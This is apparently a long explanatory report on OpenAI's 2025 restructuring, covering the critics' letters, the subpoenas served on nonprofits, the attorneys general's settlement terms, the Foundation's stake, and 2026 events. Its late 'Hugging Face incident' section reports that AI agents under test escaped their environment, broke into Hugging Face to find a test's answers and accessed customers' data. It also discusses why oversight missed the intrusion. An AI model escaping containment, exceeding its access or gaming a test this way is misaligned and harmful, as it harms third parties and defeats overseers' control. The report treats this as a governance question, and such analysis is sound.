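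The lawyers were less fair when they accused the petitioners of misdescribing the plan. OpenAI was still proposing to eliminate the nonprofit's control when the petitioners wrote in April that it was. The Mozilla comparison is also imperfect, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company and has no outside shareholders to satisfy.

OpenAI and its critics agreed on the central legal point, that a PBC's directors must balance three interests. The lawyers confirmed this and said it would make the company accountable to investors while keeping it faithful to its mission.

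| | Existing structure | PBC as OpenAI described it on 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit, as sole manager | The PBC's directors |
| What the nonprofit can decide | Anything about the business | Who the directors are, and whether to allow major changes such as a sale |
| What comes first if profit and mission conflict | The mission | Neither automatically |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
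| How attorneys general can protect the mission | Through the nonprofit's power to manage the company | Through the nonprofit's narrower powers over the PBC |

Dorff and Whitmer answered in June that the consent rights were necessary but "far from sufficient". They warned that if the nonprofit could not manage the company, the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". They also wanted the PBC's charter to explain what it would mean for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, so that the public could hold OpenAI to a more definite standard.

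Their warning is less pressing in the short term if, as Taylor said, the two boards would probably have the same members at first. Directors who sit on both boards would not need anyone to tell them about a dangerous model, and they could stop it themselves. But they would have to put the mission first on the nonprofit's board and balance it against profit on the PBC's. The nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors would also be little threat, since the directors would be removing themselves.

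### SoftBank's view of the change

On 13 May SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told a press conference that "nothing has really changed" about OpenAI's restructuring. He said that he did not think OpenAI was going in the wrong direction and that SoftBank had expected this, according to NBC DFW. He also repeated SoftBank's end-of-year deadline.

Critics took the remark as a sign that the reversal was mostly cosmetic. If an investor with so much at stake saw no difference, the nonprofit's control presumably would not limit that investor's profits.

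That suspicion is reasonable, but Goto's remark is weak evidence for it. SoftBank's published terms had not mentioned nonprofit control, and the new plan still removed the caps, so he could have been happy with a nonprofit that kept real power. His remark does more to weaken the case for the December plan, because it suggests that OpenAI had never needed to end nonprofit control to get SoftBank's money.

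Taylor had said the new plan was close to the existing structure, while Goto saw little difference between it and the plan OpenAI had just abandoned. Both could be right, because Taylor was talking about who would be in charge and Goto was probably thinking about returns. Neither addressed the directors' duties. Microsoft, another investor, had not yet approved the new plan, and the Financial Times described it as the main holdout.

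### The August letter

Hinton rejoined the dispute when he signed the 4 August open letter to OpenAI. The April letter's lead authors organised it with The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofit, philanthropic and labour organisations. Their collaboration brought together critics who had disagreed in April about whether any price could make up for lost control.

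They could agree on the August letter because it was a request for information rather than for a particular outcome. Encode (2025) listed the subjects of the letter's seven questions, and OpenAI had already commented on some of those subjects.

| What the signatories asked | What OpenAI had said by then |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first? | The PBC's directors would balance the mission with other interests |
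| Will the nonprofit lose power? | It would appoint and remove directors and approve major changes |
| Do the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest? | Most directors were independent, and it had a stricter conflict-of-interest policy |
| Will OpenAI keep the profit caps and use excess profits for humanity's benefit? | Ordinary stock would replace the caps |
| Will it commercialise AGI? | No clear commitment |
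| Will it keep to its Charter, including the promise not to compete with a project close to AGI? | No commitment that the Charter would bind the PBC |
| Will it publish the for-profit company's operating agreement? | The agreement was not public |

The request for the operating agreement was probably the most useful. OpenAI had quoted parts of it, but without the full list of powers that the nonprofit held as manager, nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices could check Taylor's claim that the new structure was close to the old one.

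Al-Sibai reported that the signatories called themselves the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission" because OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity. They complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" and making a deal on humanity's behalf without showing anyone the contract.

Everyone is a beneficiary in the sense that the charitable purpose covers all of humanity. But this does not give each person a right to see OpenAI's contracts or sue it, because the attorney general enforces that purpose. The signatories' remark about the two sides of the table was a stronger argument. The nonprofit's directors were deciding how much power and money the nonprofit should get from a company they also controlled, and their interests in that company could affect what they thought was fair.

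OpenAI does not seem to have answered the seven questions directly. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, a forum post about the letter, said the company had not publicly responded, though this is thin evidence. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* on 11 September, Taylor (2025) repeated that the nonprofit would keep control and announced that its stake in the PBC would exceed $100 billion. He also said that OpenAI had described the arrangement in a non-binding agreement with Microsoft.

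The stake was more than three times the minimum Public Citizen had once demanded. Public Citizen still urged the authorities the next day to reject OpenAI's plans "categorically". It had wanted the money to go to independent charities, but OpenAI proposed to leave it with the existing nonprofit.

### The subpoenas to nonprofit critics

While critics were asking OpenAI for documents, the company was using subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over information, against some of its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported in October that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of its court battle with Musk.

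OpenAI served the first known subpoenas in early August, around the time of the open letter. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that one was addressed to Encode and another to Calvin personally. In an account reproduced in TheZvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, heard from his roommate on 19 August that a man was at their door with legal papers.

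OpenAI's explanation was that competitors might be secretly behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it wanted to know whether groups that had recently started criticising the restructuring had coordinated with Musk, and who paid for their campaigns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, one of the two lawyers who had signed the 15 May letter, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". Kwon added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was normal.

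OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. It had accused him in court of using a sham takeover bid and other tactics to damage the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. If Musk had secretly funded these groups, that would have been relevant to the dispute and would have embarrassed those that claimed to be independent of him.

The recipients objected mainly to how much information OpenAI wanted. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that it asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven groups had no part in Musk's lawsuit. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees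 and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have happily told them he didn't.

Calvin also objected that OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on how it should fit with other standards. His reply does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about the bill for a lawsuit about Musk's donations. OpenAI could have tested its suspicion with a narrow request for records of funding and contact with Musk. The broader requests could also have shown OpenAI how its critics worked with lawmakers and the press, so the claim of intimidation is at least plausible, whatever OpenAI intended.

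Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk. Hinton had welcomed the April letter partly because Musk was not involved in it, but its organisers still had to prove that he wasn't. Some recipients of the subpoenas said that insurers had since refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down. Several OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas.

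## The October 2025 settlement and its terms

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, a little under three months after the August letter. Bonta's office had signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the nonprofit, dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Both officials had been asked by the critics to stop the plan, but they let it go ahead on about 20 conditions, largely the same in the two states.

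In the MOU, which the California Attorney General (2025) published in full, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, but he did not endorse it or find that it would advance OpenAI's mission. He relied on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither California nor Delaware publicly answered the April signatories' main question, whether the directors had the legal power to restructure OpenAI at all. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, not objecting may still count as ratifying the deal in Delaware.

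### Deaths among ChatGPT users and the last negotiations

Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. She wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

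By September 2025 the two attorneys general were also worried about ChatGPT's safety. They met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and wrote to its board on 5 September about "deeply troubling" reports of dangerous conversations with chatbots, including the suicide of a young Californian, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely (MLex, 2025). Miller (2025) reports in *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn* that they thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was where it needed to be on safety.

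Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* (2025) notes that attorneys general from many states had recently written to AI companies about protecting children. Bonta and Jennings had more leverage than the others because OpenAI needed something from them. They also read OpenAI's charitable purpose more broadly than most of the critics had. Hinton and the other April signatories were mainly concerned with who would control AGI, while Bonta and Jennings applied the same purpose to a product that teenagers were already using.

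Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that OpenAI was adding parental controls and working on software to estimate users' ages. Bonta pointed out that the pending restructuring gave OpenAI another reason to make these changes. On 27 October, the date of the MOU, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis.

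The MOU contains only one sentence on the subject, in which OpenAI agrees to continue taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others. That sentence sets no standard for the measures. The MOU's conditions on corporate control are much more specific.

### Control through Class N shares

When the deal closed, the renamed nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a separate kind of stock, called Class N, which lets it choose the board even though a 26% stake would not be enough to do so at most companies.

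Class N stock carries the right to appoint and remove every director of the PBC. That right doesn't depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it remains even if new share issues reduce its 26% stake. There may be only one Class N share. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the company's certificate of incorporation allows for 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the odd one is probably the Foundation's.

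The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval, as holder of the Class N stock, before it can do any of the following:

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its main assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for some Class B stock, create other shares that can vote in elections of directors;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

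This largely meets the May critics' request for lasting powers. But the Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N stock, and the MOU requires only that the Foundation notify California's attorney general before making changes that weaken the stock's rights.

The other shareholders have one power over the board. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose any replacement. For now, they are fairly unlikely to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep. If votes match the ownership figures at closing, they hold 74% and would need about nine-tenths of their own votes, including Microsoft's.

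That would be more likely if the Foundation sold its ordinary shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (July 2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar pointed out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake at any time and still control the board. Both belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned stock market listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed such risks.

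They are right that the Foundation's power to appoint directors depends only on its Class N shares, and that the terms don't require it to notify California if it sells ordinary shares. But their complaint is odd for defenders of the nonprofit, because they mainly warned that investors might own a company run by a charity with no financial stake in it. A sale could even help the mission, since directors who no longer gained from a high share price would find it easier to delay a profitable model. But the Foundation would also lose the votes that make it hard for other shareholders to remove a director for being too cautious.

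OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. On its website, it describes the Foundation's shares as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". This suggests that it does not intend to separate ownership from control, although it has not promised to keep the shares.

### What directors must put first

The most important condition changes the legal duty of the PBC's directors so that, on safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, where the May critics had wanted it.

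On other matters, the directors still balance the mission against profit and other interests. If OpenAI's staff found that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, the directors could not consider the revenue lost by withholding it. They could consider revenue when deciding how much to charge hospitals for the same model. Other decisions are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company might oppose a law that would make AI safer but reduce its profits. Decisions about how quickly to expand computing power, or how much of it to reserve for safety research, could also fall under either standard.

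The MOU defines safety and security issues only as including everything that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It remains part of the nonprofit, and the PBC had to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

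This restores part of what the nonprofit lost when it stopped managing the business. In the earlier example of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the committee could forbid the release without persuading or replacing the PBC's directors. It can only do so if it learns about the danger, so its chair, Carnegie Mellon researcher Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all PBC board and committee meetings and to receive the information the directors receive. He is not allowed to sit on the PBC's board.

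The breadth of the committee's powers is hard to gauge because they come from an unpublished OpenAI board resolution of 15 September 2024, and its approval right has to be consistent with earlier practice. The committee already existed in April 2025, when the critics complained of rushed safety tests. The settlement made its powers harder to remove but did not clearly expand them, and it did not require OpenAI to give the committee staff. The May authors thought part-time directors could not realistically supervise thousands of employees without full-time help.

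### The same people on two boards

Every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

At closing, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the PBC's board, and that number would fall only to seven once a second director served only on the Foundation's board. Page Hedley, who had co-written the April letter, said the overlap significantly undermined the Foundation's right to hire and fire, according to Obsolete. Todor Markov, another former employee, was less worried and thought the outcome was better than he had expected, because directors who sit on both boards still owe a duty to the mission, and an attorney general can enforce it.

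Markov's point holds if someone can show that a director put the company first, which is hard to prove when the same person made both decisions in the same week. OpenAI must train these directors annually on their two sets of duties, and the trainers include the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

If the directors were mainly loyal to the company, Class N would protect them from large investors and do little for the mission. Public Citizen had raised this problem in September, when Robert Weissman said the plan would shield OpenAI from "basic shareholder accountability" while turning the nonprofit into something like a corporate foundation. Both complaints are true if the nonprofit's directors do not act independently, because then neither investors nor the public can easily hold them to account.

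A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have interests that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides whether they have such interests. Altman clearly does not qualify. Obsolete reports that watchdog groups had found possible conflicts involving three others, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses are OpenAI customers or could gain from its success. If all three failed a stricter test, only four of the eight directors at closing would have been independent, one short of a majority. A business relationship does not prove bias, but this condition would have been much stronger if someone outside the company decided which directors were independent.

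### What the two states can check

California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to its mission, a loss of Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office may hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice does not count as filed until it is complete, so OpenAI cannot use up the notice period while documents are missing.

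California did not gain a veto, so if Bonta or a successor objects to a proposal, they must persuade OpenAI or go to court. Three weeks' notice leaves little time to prepare a lawsuit about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes over the MOU, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

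Executives of the PBC must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not normally require of a PBC. Delaware Public Media (2025) reports that Delaware would also monitor the company quarterly, and quotes Jennings: "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit".

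The attorneys general gave up the ability to hold the nonprofit's board responsible for every decision about the business in exchange for this more regular contact. They may still see more of OpenAI than before, because they previously had no scheduled meetings or written list of promises to check. The new arrangement is probably better for detecting obvious breaches but worse if OpenAI harms the mission in a way the list doesn't cover.

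OpenAI's promise to stay in California is conditional. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Under the MOU, OpenAI will keep both headquarters there, subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. A board that decided it could serve the mission better from Texas could give 21 days' notice and argue that its duties required the move.

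OpenAI's location matters for more than jobs and taxes because Bonta's authority over the company comes largely from the charitable assets in his state. On the day of the settlement, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete contrasts this with a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving if the restructuring failed. Both could be true if the company changed its mind. Either way, a possible departure was part of the background to the negotiations.

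### What the nonprofit receives, and what it gave up

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. In January 2025, the press had reported a planned stake of around $30 billion. At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, 26% would have been worth only $41 billion, so most of the increase came from the company's rising valuation.

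The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price is above that level. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) warned investors that they could not calculate how much it would dilute their holdings.

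In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above investors' profit caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two precisely, but a simple example shows when each is better. It rests on these assumptions:

- Under the old structure the nonprofit held 2% of the ordinary profits, as the press reported in 2023, and all the profits above the caps.
- The caps applied once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total. This is an invented round number, because the real limit is secret. A second version uses $6.2 trillion, to allow for ten of the reported annual rises in the caps.
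- The company's value equals everything it will ever pay out, and no new shares dilute the Foundation's 26%.

| Value of the company | Old structure, caps reached at $1 trillion | Old structure, caps reached at $6.2 trillion | New 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 trillion |
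| $30 trillion | $29.02 trillion | $23.92 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the new stake is worth 13 times as much as the old one, but at $30 trillion it is worth about a third as much, even assuming the caps had risen for ten years. The two stakes have equal value when the company is worth about 1.3 times the level at which the caps apply.

The $30 trillion value is close to the $30.9 trillion that Obsolete derives from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Even a small chance of that outcome can affect the comparison. If OpenAI could end up worth only either $500 billion or $30 trillion, the old structure with the higher caps would be worth more on average once the chance of the larger outcome reached about 0.7%.

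The warrant would add little to the value of the Foundation's holdings unless it is very large. Suppose it lets the Foundation buy shares equal to 5% of the company at ten times the closing price. At a valuation of $30 trillion, those shares would be worth $1.25 trillion more than the Foundation paid for them, bringing its total to about $9 trillion. To match even the smaller of the old payouts, the warrant would have to cover roughly 64% of the company. The Information reported that the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion, so the real terms could be more generous at lower valuations.

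*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's tax filing for the end of 2025 listed $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are probably the warrant; if so, it added about a fifth to the value of the ordinary stake. That is a large sum for a charity, but it does not come close to replacing the old claim on a $30 trillion company.

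The best argument for the exchange is that it gives the nonprofit money early enough to help prevent a disaster. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment, without a schedule, to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old structure, it would have had far less to spend if the company had stayed at $500 billion. This argument supports giving the nonprofit a bigger ordinary stake, but it isn't a reason for the public to also lose all of the profits above the caps. Neither OpenAI nor the states published calculations to show that the exchange was fair.

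The May authors also worried that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, so rushing out a model this year would gain little unless it made the company more valuable in the long run. The old right to all profits above the caps probably gave the Foundation a stronger reason to want enormous profits than the warrant does.

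### The six safeguards after the settlement

The April letter had listed six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk. One survived more or less intact.

| Safeguard | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Weakened | The mission comes first on safety and security, but directors balance it with profit elsewhere |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Weakened | The nonprofit's directors still have this duty, but the nonprofit no longer manages the business |
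| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Lost | Every investor now holds ordinary stock |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Kept, on paper | It is now a written condition, though the PBC's board judges independence |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | The PBC will own it |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Unclear | The PBC must publish the Charter, but its certificate does not include the commitment |

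Besides changing who would own AGI, the settlement let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel had verified, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI could at least in theory have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", while admitting that nonprofit ownership of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

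The nonprofit kept some powers under the settlement. The PBC must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff for free. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit's safety committee could also block the company from releasing an AGI the committee considered dangerous. But the nonprofit cannot decide on its own to give AGI to a government or offer it cheaply to poor countries, because those decisions mostly concern who benefits from the technology rather than whether it is safe.

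Not For Private Gain counted the stop-and-assist commitment as kept, because the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office had told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Counting the commitment as kept is a bit optimistic. The MOU obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, describes it as the principles the PBC "will use", and does not mention the promise to stop competing. Rewriting the Charter is not among the changes that require 21 days' notice. The May authors acknowledged that the commitment would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the PBC legally. An attorney general could still accuse OpenAI of breaking its word if it ignored a rival that clearly qualified, but would have to win a difficult argument about what OpenAI had promised.

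### How each side judged the result

Much of the disagreement about the settlement comes from what people compared it with. It looks good compared with the December 2024 plan, but much worse compared with the structure OpenAI had used since 2019.

Jennings credited herself and Bonta with OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. She said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", which is a fair description of the rules for safety and security decisions. Bonta said his office had secured concessions that ensured OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. His claim is harder to accept, given how much the nonprofit could lose if OpenAI became extremely profitable.

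Taylor presented the deal as a simplification that left the nonprofit in charge. He acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general and said the company was better for them. He also called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim has some basis, since few competitors have a charity that appoints the whole board and can halt a release. But Taylor was comparing OpenAI with companies that never made the same promises to the public.

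The harshest critics focused on money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, as Obsolete reports, and argued that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the company, before counting its rights above the caps. His argument about the caps is stronger than his argument about control, because a seller can ask for a full control premium only if it gives up full control, and the nonprofit kept the right to choose the board and to stop unsafe releases. The Midas Project, one of the groups behind the August letter, thought OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history for the public, because it had voluntarily given so much value to private investors. That depends on the secret caps and on whether OpenAI ever becomes valuable enough to reach them.

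In Obsolete, Lovely called the settlement a relative success on governance but an enormous loss on the profit caps. The caps would apply only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, and he concluded that the company and its investors had fought so hard to remove them because they now saw a real chance of that happening. His explanation is plausible, since even a small chance of a very large payout is worth a lot, though investors had also wanted familiar terms.

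Lovely also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the attorneys general should have allowed the deal only if OpenAI showed that it would serve the mission better than the existing structure. That is stricter than the standard in *Oberly v. Kirby*, which bars actions that clearly threaten a charity's purpose. OpenAI could argue that its fundraising problems were the greater threat. Lovely doubted this, and suspected that the two attorneys general, as elected officials, had been reluctant to confront such a powerful company. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion investment around the same time, so a refusal would have had immediate consequences.

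The critics who had done most of the legal work gave their written assessment in November. Everyone who had written the May follow-up letter signed the assessment except Michael Dorff, and Hinton again did not sign. The four signatories thought the outcome was much better than the first plan, mainly because of the rules on safety decisions, but wrote that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission". They thought OpenAI could still do most of what its mission required but had lost some of the protections against departing from it.

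This is the most convincing of the assessments because it separates the gains since December 2024 from the losses since 2019, though it is perhaps a little generous about the Charter. It said much would depend on what OpenAI did next and listed five things to watch over the following year: whether directors on both boards took their separate duties seriously, whether the Foundation found a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it appointed a qualified chief executive other than Altman, whether the safety committee got proper staff, and whether OpenAI made more information public, starting with the terms of the warrant and the resolution on the committee's powers.

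## How the settlement has been tested in 2026

Less than seven months after OpenAI completed its restructuring, a jury ended the best-known lawsuit over it without deciding whether the restructuring was legal. The trial of Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI began on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and Musk testified over three days. By then he was asking that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that Altman lose his seat on its board. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the verdict would smooth OpenAI's path to a stock market listing.

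### What the verdict left open

A statute of limitations is a deadline for bringing a lawsuit, usually counted from when people know, or should know, that someone has wronged them. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than five years before Musk filed the case in August 2024. A late claim fails even if everything in it is true, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had deceived Musk when it accepted his donations.

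The verdict also left open whether those donations had created a charitable trust, a question Gonzalez Rogers had set aside in March 2025 for trial. The April 2025 letter rested mainly on a different claim, that OpenAI's directors had no power to give up nonprofit control, whatever anyone had promised a donor. A win for Musk would have helped the letter's signatories politically but would not necessarily have settled that claim. An appeal would not settle things quickly either, because a higher court that disagreed about the deadline would probably send Musk's claims back for another trial.

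The trial was also narrower than many critics of OpenAI would have liked. Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, who had supported Encode's brief, could discuss as a witness. Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk, Russell's main reason for defending nonprofit control, was outside the scope of the trial.

### Directors' outside interests

The evidence gave critics new material about OpenAI's directors. Within days of the verdict, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

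The figures come from *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement. The critics probably belonged to the same coalition, since they describe a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own. OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the MOU. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

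The figures don't establish the pattern of self-dealing that the critics allege. A director can own part of a supplier without the company overpaying, and can leave the decision to colleagues who have no stake in it. But the figures strengthen an older objection to the settlement, that the PBC's own board decides which of its directors are independent. D'Angelo was one of the directors whose independence watchdogs had questioned in 2025.

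### Paul Christiano and the two boards

The settlement gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI named Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to get language models to do what people intend.

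| | At closing, October 2025 | After Christiano's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the Foundation | 9 | 11 |
| Also on the PBC's board | 8 | 9 |
| On the Foundation's board only | Kolter | Kolter and Christiano |

In November 2025 the Not For Private Gain lawyers and campaigners hoped for a new independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description well. The critics suspect, though, that OpenAI chose him partly for good publicity during an uproar over safety. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

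His vote counts the same whatever OpenAI's motive was. The bigger problem is that he and Kolter have only two of the Foundation board's eleven votes. OpenAI could have kept all three directors it added in 2026 off the company's board, but in July it put the other two, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards. The share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board therefore fell only from 89% to 82%.

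### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering. Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating how the company handled user safety, user data and the protection of children, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The investigation was about OpenAI's products rather than its structure.

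After a listing, the Foundation would still have the power to choose the PBC's directors through its Class N shares, but its ordinary stake could well shrink. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26% to about 23.6%. The Foundation might still be richer if the share price was high, but it would have a smaller claim on any later growth.

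EyesOnOpenAI wanted Bonta to act before the listing. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure it received what it was owed. It also asked him to check whether the Foundation's structure and its compliance with the MOU protected the assets from conflicts of interest. The timing matters because once thousands of outside investors have bought shares at a market price, moving part of the company to the nonprofit becomes much harder without taking from people who had no part in the 2025 deal.

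The listing could also help the critics. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its ownership, its main risks and its dealings with its directors. OpenAI may therefore have to publish details it has kept private since 2025, including the terms of the Foundation's warrant. The public has to wait for these details because a confidential filing goes to the regulator first.

### The Hugging Face incident

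In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of experimental models' hacking abilities, hundreds of AI agents running on those models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customers' datasets.

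The attorneys general had demanded special rules for this sort of event. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the mission-first rule for the PBC's directors the most important of the settlement's 20 concessions.

OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the safety committee's veto over releases could not have prevented the incident. The committee would have needed to question how the company ran its tests, which would have required knowing that something was wrong. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see doesn't help if managers don't have the information either. In November 2025 his committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. A committee with its own technical experts might have asked how the company would notice an escape, though it might also have accepted the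 same assurances OpenAI gave the public.

It is harder to say whether any director broke the mission-first rule. Someone would have to show that directors made a decision about the tests and let commercial considerations influence it. The settlement describes the rule as a duty of directors, so if managers made all the relevant choices, it may not have applied to anyone in the way its supporters had hoped.

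### How Delaware and California responded

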